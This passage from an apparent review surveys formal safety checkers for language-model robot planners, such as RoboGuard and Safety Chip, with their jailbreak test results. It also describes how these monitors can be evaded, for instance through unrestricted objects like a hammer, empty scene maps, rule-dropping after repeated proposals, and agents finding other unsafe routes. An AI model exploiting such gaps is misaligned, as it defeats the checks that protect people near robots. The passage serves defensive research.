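A monitor can never report that a running arm has violated the rule "eventually return home", because the arm could still return later. A plan, however, has a last step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore defines plan safety with a version of temporal logic for finite sequences. Under this definition, a plan that ends without a return home violates the rule, so a checker can reject it before the robot moves.

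*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, Safety Chip, that checks each action as a language model proposes it. In one example, a real robot had to deliver a book to a shelf under ten rules, one of which required it to visit the television afterwards. When the model marked the task finished without this visit, Safety Chip blocked it from stopping, and the model added the missing trip.

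The check shows only that the plan contains the trip. If the battery runs out on the way, the robot breaks a rule that its plan satisfied.

### How RoboGuard derives its rules

RoboGuard (2025; journal version 2026) is meant for robots whose planner may be under attack. Some users can word a harmful request so that a language model plans it anyway. RoboGuard therefore treats the planner as untrusted and gets its formulas from a second language model.

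This second model receives general safety rules in English and a *scene graph*, which is a map in the form of a network. The nodes are places and objects, and the links show which places connect and where each object is. The model reasons step by step about what each rule means in this particular scene, then writes the formula. For example, if the scene graph contains a fire door, the rule "don't block emergency exits" might become

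$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{fire door}).$$

The second model doesn't receive the user's request, so wording that misleads the planner can't also mislead the second model. For this reason, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for physical machines, calls it a trusted language model.

RoboGuard then combines the formula with the proposed plan. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

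1. It converts the formula into an automaton and the plan into symbols.
2. If the plan obeys the formula, it lets the plan through.
3. If not, it constructs a plan that obeys the formula and departs from the proposed one as little as possible.

For the bucket plan, one such repair would be to leave out the ammonia.

Write $R(\varphi,\pi)$ for RoboGuard's output when it receives formula $\varphi$ and plan $\pi$. The central theorem is that

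$$\forall \pi:\quad R(\varphi,\pi) \models \varphi,$$

where $\models$ means "obeys". The proof rests on the way the algorithm builds its output. It returns only sequences that the automaton accepts, and the automaton accepts only sequences that obey the formula. The proposed plan affects which of these sequences comes out, but it can't produce one outside the set. The theorem therefore holds whether the plan comes from an attacker, a faulty model or a random number generator. It does require that some sequence obeys the formula. For rules that only forbid things, doing nothing is enough.

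### Test results for RoboGuard

Tests of RoboGuard with GPT-4o, in simulation and on a real robot, used harmful requests worded to get past the planner's own refusals. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to 2.3%, without hurting performance on safe plans. Attackers who knew more about the system did somewhat better, and the best-informed got 5.2% of unsafe plans executed.

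Without step-by-step reasoning, the robot executed 12.8% of unsafe plans, compared with 4.3% for the full system in the same experiment. The full system's rate differed by two percentage points between experiments, so small gaps between these figures mean little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably write better formulas.

### Harm that the theorem allows

RoboGuard's remaining failures came from wrong or missing formulas, so they don't contradict its theorem. In one case, the second model did not identify a hammer as a possible weapon. The formula therefore didn't restrict the hammer, and a plan to use it as a weapon satisfied the formula.

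In the extreme case, the robot hasn't mapped its surroundings yet and the scene graph is empty. There are no places or objects to write rules about, so the formula contains no constraints. Every plan satisfies it, so the theorem is true but doesn't protect anyone. A designer could forbid the robot to enter unmapped areas, but then it could never map them. A smaller gap of the same kind appears when the camera misses a person, because the formula has no rules about that person.

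Because RoboGuard shields its second model, rewording a request doesn't affect its formula. This gives it an advantage over the learned judges described earlier, which an attacker may fool by rewording a request many times. But a gap in the formula remains for every request, so an attacker who discovers that hammers are unrestricted can exploit this repeatedly in the same scene.

The shielding also blocks information that could help, such as a request that shows whether the user wants the hammer to hang a picture or to threaten someone.

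### Errors in translating rules

Models often mistranslate English into formal languages. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the right meaning. Such translations usually have valid syntax, so software doesn't flag the mistakes. A single safety rule may be easier to translate than a whole planning problem. But if a robot has ten rules and each translation has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

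Some errors are easy to overlook. In *VerifyLLM* (2025), Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov translate the instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve" as

$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{heat} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{add} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{serve},$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some step" and $\wedge$ means "and". This formula requires all three actions but says nothing about their order. A robot that serves an empty cup and then heats the water obeys it. The formula $\mathbf{F}(\text{heat} \wedge \mathbf{F}(\text{add} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\text{serve}))$ would require the right order. Grigorev and colleagues run each formula through Spot, a software library for temporal logic, but only to check its syntax, and both versions pass that test.

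A single operator can also change what a rule demands. Yang and colleagues illustrate their translator with "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", which becomes

$$\neg\,\text{grabbed}(\text{pie})\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{in}(\text{salmon}, \text{freezer}).$$

Unlike $\mathbf{W}$, the operator $\mathbf{U}$ ("until") requires the second event to happen. A robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish obeys the English rule but breaks the formula. Yang and colleagues use $\mathbf{W}$ for another rule of the same form. The formula with $\mathbf{U}$ also refers to a freezer instead of a fridge, which may make no difference in their simulator but would in a kitchen that has both.

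Their experiments show how much such errors matter. Experts in temporal logic wrote English rules for 20 tasks in simulated homes, with up to five rules per task. A 2023 version of GPT-4 translated the rules into formulas, and the team ran the tasks with both the raw formulas and formulas that the experts had checked. For comparison, the team also put the English rules directly into the planner's instructions. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered handling objects.

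| How the planner got the rules | Safe runs, rooms | Successful runs, rooms | Safe runs, objects | Successful runs, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| As unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| As checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% safety rate follows largely from the design. Yang and colleagues count a run as unsafe if it reaches a state that the automaton forbids. The monitor blocks every action that leads to such a state, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The 98% success rate is more informative because it shows that the planner nearly always found another way to finish the task. Unchecked formulas lowered both rates, because a mistranslated rule can permit a forbidden action or block a necessary one.

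Formulas helped most when there were many rules. On a real robot, the planner that received the rules in English followed all of them in 75% of runs when there were fewer than five, and in none when there were more than five. The planner with checked formulas followed all the rules in every run, even with ten. A current model would probably follow ten English rules better than GPT-4 did.

Blocking unsafe steps doesn't always leave a usable plan. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of software agents that handle customer transactions, in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Safety Chip shows the planner which rule an action would break. This may partly explain its better results, but its tasks were also simpler.

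Checking a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts, but few households or small laboratories have anyone who can do either. Researchers have therefore tried to make the translation into formulas more reliable. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, the SELP system has a model write several formulas and then takes a vote. This removes occasional errors, but if the model misreads a rule the same way every time, the wrong formula wins the vote. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, replace free text with a series of questions that have fixed answers. On three benchmarks, their translator was at least as accurate as the best language models that can run locally, and it used as little as a tenth of the time and energy. A wrong answer can still produce a well-formed formula with the wrong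 meaning.

### Who writes the rule and who checks the plan

Other systems get their formal rules in different ways. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write conditions that must hold before, during and after each action. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) has a model derive rules from a planner's past mistakes. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recordings of human driving. The table compares these systems with the ones already described.

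| System | Source of the rule | Checker | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | A shielded language model, from general rules and a scene graph | Automaton | The final plan obeys the formula |
| Safety Chip | An expert, who also checks a model's translation | Automaton | Approved actions obey the formula |
| SafePlan | A language model | A language model | None |
| VerifyLLM | A language model | A language model | The formula has valid syntax |
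| LogicGuard | A language model, from past runs | Automaton | Approved actions obey the current rules |
| EvoPlan | A search program, from recordings | A program that calculates speeds and distances | The predicted movement obeys the formula |

SafePlan uses logical notation only in its instructions to a language model. Before picking up a cup, for example, the robot must be where the cup is, have a free hand and be able to pick things up, and the cup must be on the list of objects in the scene. Afterwards, the robot must be holding the cup. A language model judges whether these conditions hold, so there is no proof that its verdict is correct.

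SafePlan also screens requests before planning starts. It permits whatever the model does not classify as forbidden, whereas a gate that requires proofs refuses by default. Obi and colleagues tested the screening on 621 requests, 494 of them unsafe. The last two columns show the share of unsafe requests that a model accepted plus the share of safe requests that it refused, as in the same-verdict argument.

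| Model | Unsafe requests accepted with SafePlan | Safe requests accepted with SafePlan | Sum of errors without SafePlan | Sum of errors with SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.1% | 70.9% | 61% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 61.4% | 74% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.7% | 57.5% | 86% | 50% |

The sums fell for all three models, so the screening did more than make the models stricter. But with screening, they refused between 29% and 43% of the safe requests, all of which they had accepted without it.

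Obi and colleagues then used a simulator to test the conditions for individual actions on 18 tasks that earlier systems tended to fail. Average success rose from 22% to between 84% and 95%, but they counted blocking a faulty program as a success. SafePlan with GPT-4o therefore scored 100% on one group of tasks without running any programs. Many of the faults were harmless in themselves, such as code that referred to an object missing from the scene. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a later system, SafeGate, which passes its conditions to an SMT solver, software that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together.

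VerifyLLM also uses a language model to judge the plan. The model examines each action together with its neighbours and can move, remove or add steps. The corrected plans averaged 9.47 ordering errors, compared with 9.80 without the temporal-logic formula and 16.48 without the model's review, so the formula contributed little. These counts overstate real mistakes because Grigorev and colleagues compare each plan with a reference plan position by position. If a plan leaves out the first step, every later step can count as an error.

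Other evidence also favours a separate checker. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions, mainly because the models confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A system that used a symbolic program for verification broke no constraints in 28,080 runs and succeeded in 80.1% of them. As with Safety Chip, the absence of violations depends on the constraints being correct.

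LogicGuard uses an automaton mostly to prevent wasted effort. After a run, a second model looks for failed or pointless actions and writes rules against them, such as "if you have a wooden pickaxe, don't make another". On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. In the game Minecraft, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

LogicGuard has two drawbacks for preventing harm. Its second model learns from failures, so a failure has to happen before the model can help prevent another. That is acceptable in a game but not when a robot is handling a knife. LogicGuard also drops a rule if the planner proposes breaking it too often. This helps when a rule is too strict, but if it applied to safety rules, the planner could remove one by repeatedly proposing the forbidden action.

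The available symbols also limit which rules a model can write. Gokhale and colleagues give the example of placing four plates in four boxes, one in each, which can be done in 24 ways. If each plate and box has its own symbol, a formula has to allow for all 24, and the model struggled to write it. In household tasks, LogicGuard failed most often because its symbols were not expressive enough.

### From a symbol to a motion

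The symbol "goto(kitchen)" specifies the robot's destination, but not its route, its speed, what it is carrying or who is in the way. Suppose a rule forbids "goto(nursery)" and the plan contains only "goto(kitchen)". The automaton accepts the plan, but the robot still enters the nursery if the shortest route leads through it. A designer could instead base the rule on a symbol that becomes true whenever the robot's measured position is inside the nursery. To check that rule in advance, the gate would need the planned route, which the language model's plan doesn't include.

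Symbols that describe the result of an action can also be wrong. In the bucket example, "rinse(bucket)" returns the automaton to "clear" even if the rinse leaves bleach behind. In the book delivery, one rule required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book, and the monitor let the robot take the book after the action "touch coffee machine". The touch may well have switched the machine on, but Yang and colleagues assumed that no mechanical failures would occur. Their method also assumes that every symbol has the correct truth value. If the robot misses the button and the system still records the machine as on, a plan can satisfy the formula while the robot breaks the rule.

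*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner whose plans are correct relative to the translated formula, the objects the system matched to the user's words, and the modelled actions. This does not guarantee that the robot will carry out the plan successfully. The matching can also fail in ordinary situations. For example, a robot with the rule "never pick up the phone" might lift a tray with the phone on it while the symbol for holding the phone stays false.

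EvoPlan narrows the gap by using *signal temporal logic*, in which formulas refer to measured quantities such as speed and distance instead of symbols. A conventional program first checks that the actions in the plan fit together. Navigation software then turns each action into a series of waypoints, and EvoPlan checks the predicted movement before the robot carries it out. One of its rules is that the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle or person must always be at least 0.48 metres. The formula also yields a margin,

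$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 0.48\big).$$

If the route's closest approach is 0.60 metres, the margin is 0.12 and the route passes. If it is 0.40 metres, the margin is −0.08 and the planner has to find another route.

Nukapotula and colleagues derived a rule from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. All the recordings showed acceptable behaviour, so the team created bad examples by altering them, for instance by making the robot faster or bringing it closer to people. A search program then looked for a formula that separated the acceptable examples from the bad ones. The resulting formula has 17 clauses, each of which must always hold. One requires a clearance of 0.6 metres unless at least three people are nearby. The robot may therefore pass closer to people in a crowd, presumably because the human drivers did so. A rule derived this way describes what people did, which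 may differ from what is safe.

On its own, the formula predicts contact poorly. In simulated encounters, it flagged 52% of 1,696 contacts with people and wrongly flagged 22% of 2,599 periods without contact. It was more useful as part of a shield that predicted the effects of each available action several steps ahead and replaced risky choices. With one navigation program, the shield reduced the share of runs ending in a collision with a person from 38.1% to 18.5%. A separate formula derived from driving records reduced collisions in a driving simulator from 14 to 4.

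The team also ran five simulated factory missions with 9 to 15 people walking around. One mission ended in a collision because the crowd kept the planner from finding a permitted route in time.

On a real robot in an office, Nukapotula and colleagues replaced the 17-clause formula with a simpler monitor that required one metre of clearance. The robot came no closer than 0.975 metres to anyone. After a violation, it typically took 220 milliseconds to adjust its route and 18 seconds to get a new plan from the language model. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 35 centimetres during the route adjustment and almost 29 metres during the replanning. A new plan can take the robot around a blocked corridor, but a motion-level check has to stop it from hitting anyone while it waits for that plan.
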